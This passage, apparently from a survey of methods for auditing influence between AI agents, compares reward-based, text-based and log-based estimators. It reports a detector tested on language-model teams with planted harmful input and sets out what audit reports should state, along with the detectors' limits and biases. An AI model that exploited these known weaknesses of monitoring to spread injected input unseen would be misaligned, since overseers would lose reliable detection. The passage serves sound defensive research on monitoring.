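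Errors in Q also make independent agents look influential, because the highest of several noisy values is always above the lowest. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average false impact is 0.11 with two actions and 0.23 with five. In the experiments, the researchers compared the estimates with exact impacts in random environments with five agents, five states and two actions. The errors fell steadily with more data, but they ended up largest when the fewest agents depended on each other, which is consistent with this bias.

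Another test used a game in which three agents collect coins and some lose points when others take theirs. Over ten runs, the estimates matched the pattern of penalties. Exact values were not available for this game. A small estimate did not mean the agents were independent, since any agent could still block another or take its coins.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* estimates influence in conversations from only the text and a language model. The model computes the log probability of each of the target's messages twice, first with the source's earlier messages visible and then with them masked. The transfer entropy is the average difference between the two, in bits per word-piece.

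In 300 conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the estimated influence was 1.70 bits from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 bits in the opposite direction. The estimate had no clear relationship with whether the other person donated. It could still be correct, since predicting someone's words is different from changing their decision, but this result limits what an auditor could conclude about persuasion. There is no known true value to compare the estimate with, so the evidence for the measure is that it differs between groups in expected ways, for example between good and poor therapy sessions.

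*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) uses execution logs, which record messages, shared memory, tool use and runtime data such as errors and delays. It turns each event into a short list of numbers for the source and another for the target, and summarizes the target's past as a weighted average that favours recent events. Its score approximates the conditional mutual information between source and target given the target's past, using running estimates of how these numbers vary together. The method replaces negative results with zero, which biases the score upwards when there is no influence. The researchers call the score causal but define it as predictive dependence.

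The method was validated on 2,908 runs of language-model teams, some with harmful input planted at a known agent. A complete detector built on the score ranked a contaminated run above a clean one about 91% of the time, compared with 75% when cosine similarity replaced the score and 80% when mutual information that ignored the target's past replaced it. Where the harmful input had spread, the method correctly identified the entry agent in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the benchmark and the software framework. The correct answers came from the benchmarks' specifications and logs, independently of the score. These answers cover where the input entered and how it spread, but not how many nats passed between each pair of agents.

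The share of the detector's alarms that are correct also depends on how common contamination is. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector found 79% of contaminated runs in tests where about three-quarters of the scenarios were contaminated. If only 1% of runs were contaminated in ordinary use, about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

| Audit | Access needed | What it measures | Known answer for comparison |
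|---|---|---|---|
| Pieroth and colleagues | States, actions and rewards | Largest possible effect on expected reward | Exact impacts in small environments |
| Liu and colleagues | Control over what the target reads | Change in stated values | The planted change, but not the true slope |
| *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* | Text of the conversation | Predictability of the target's words | None for the amount of influence |
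| Venkatesh and colleagues | Execution logs | Predictive dependence between logged events | Where planted input entered and spread |

### Errors from the language model

Three of these audits use a language model or text embeddings in their measurements, which adds errors that collecting more conversations will not remove.

A judge model can score answers inaccurately. Liu and colleagues had two people score 224 answers, and the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.79 points on average. Random errors in the other agents' scores would make the slope too low. But if the judge overrates a writing style that the target picks up from the others, the same error affects both sets of scores and makes the slope too high.

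The choice of questions affected the ranking of the 56 values by susceptibility more than the choice of judge did. The correlation between rankings was 0.86 when a different model scored the same answers, but 0.60 when new questions were used for the same values. The results of an audit with ten questions per value may therefore depend as much on the questions as on the agent.

When a language model supplies the probabilities, the estimate depends on how well that model predicts the speakers. In the charity conversations, the persuader's estimated influence was 1.70 bits with LLaMA 3.2-3B and 2.61 bits with Mistral-7B. With both models, and with a third, the estimated influence was far greater from the persuader than in the other direction. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* therefore recommends using the same model throughout a study and warns against comparing absolute values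 between models.

The mask may inflate the estimate if the language model never saw one in training. In a separate experiment on student essays, the researchers estimated that one premise gave 0.84 bits of information per word-piece about a claim when they deleted the hidden text, and 6.68 when they masked it. They attribute the difference to changes in the words' positions, which they argue can't affect the estimates for conversations because both calculations there use text of the same length. The unfamiliar mask could still affect those estimates. An auditor could check by replacing the source's messages with messages of similar length from another conversation and repeating the whole calculation. The estimated influence should then be close to zero.

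The log-based method converts text to numbers, which discards some of its meaning and leaves many relationships to estimate from few events. Suppose ten numbers represent each of the source, the target and the target's past. Describing how all 30 vary together takes 465 variances and covariances, but a conversation of 20 turns provides only 20 examples. Venkatesh and colleagues stabilize these estimates by shrinking them, but the size of the score then depends partly on how much they shrink them.

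### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge a claim about influence only if the report describes the test as well as the result. It should include:

- the quantity and its units, the history lengths, and the agents, runs and period that it covers;
- the auditor's access to the agents, and any route between them that the record leaves out;
- the number of pairs tested, the reasons for excluding any others, and the correction for multiple tests;
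- an interval for each reported link, and the estimates that the same method gives for pairs with no link;
- what the surrogates preserve, and whether the agents were still learning;
- for each claim of absence, the smallest detectable influence at the corrected threshold, or the number of re-runs and of separate situations;
- the name and version of any language model used for scoring, its agreement with people or other models, and the results of control runs.

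The auditor should claim only what the tests support. For a pair with no reported link, the auditor might write that if one agent had copied the other with a one-step delay in 8% of steps, the test would have detected it at least 95% of the time, and that the audit did not examine longer delays or shared files. If the auditor never measured the test's power, the auditor can report only that the test found no link.
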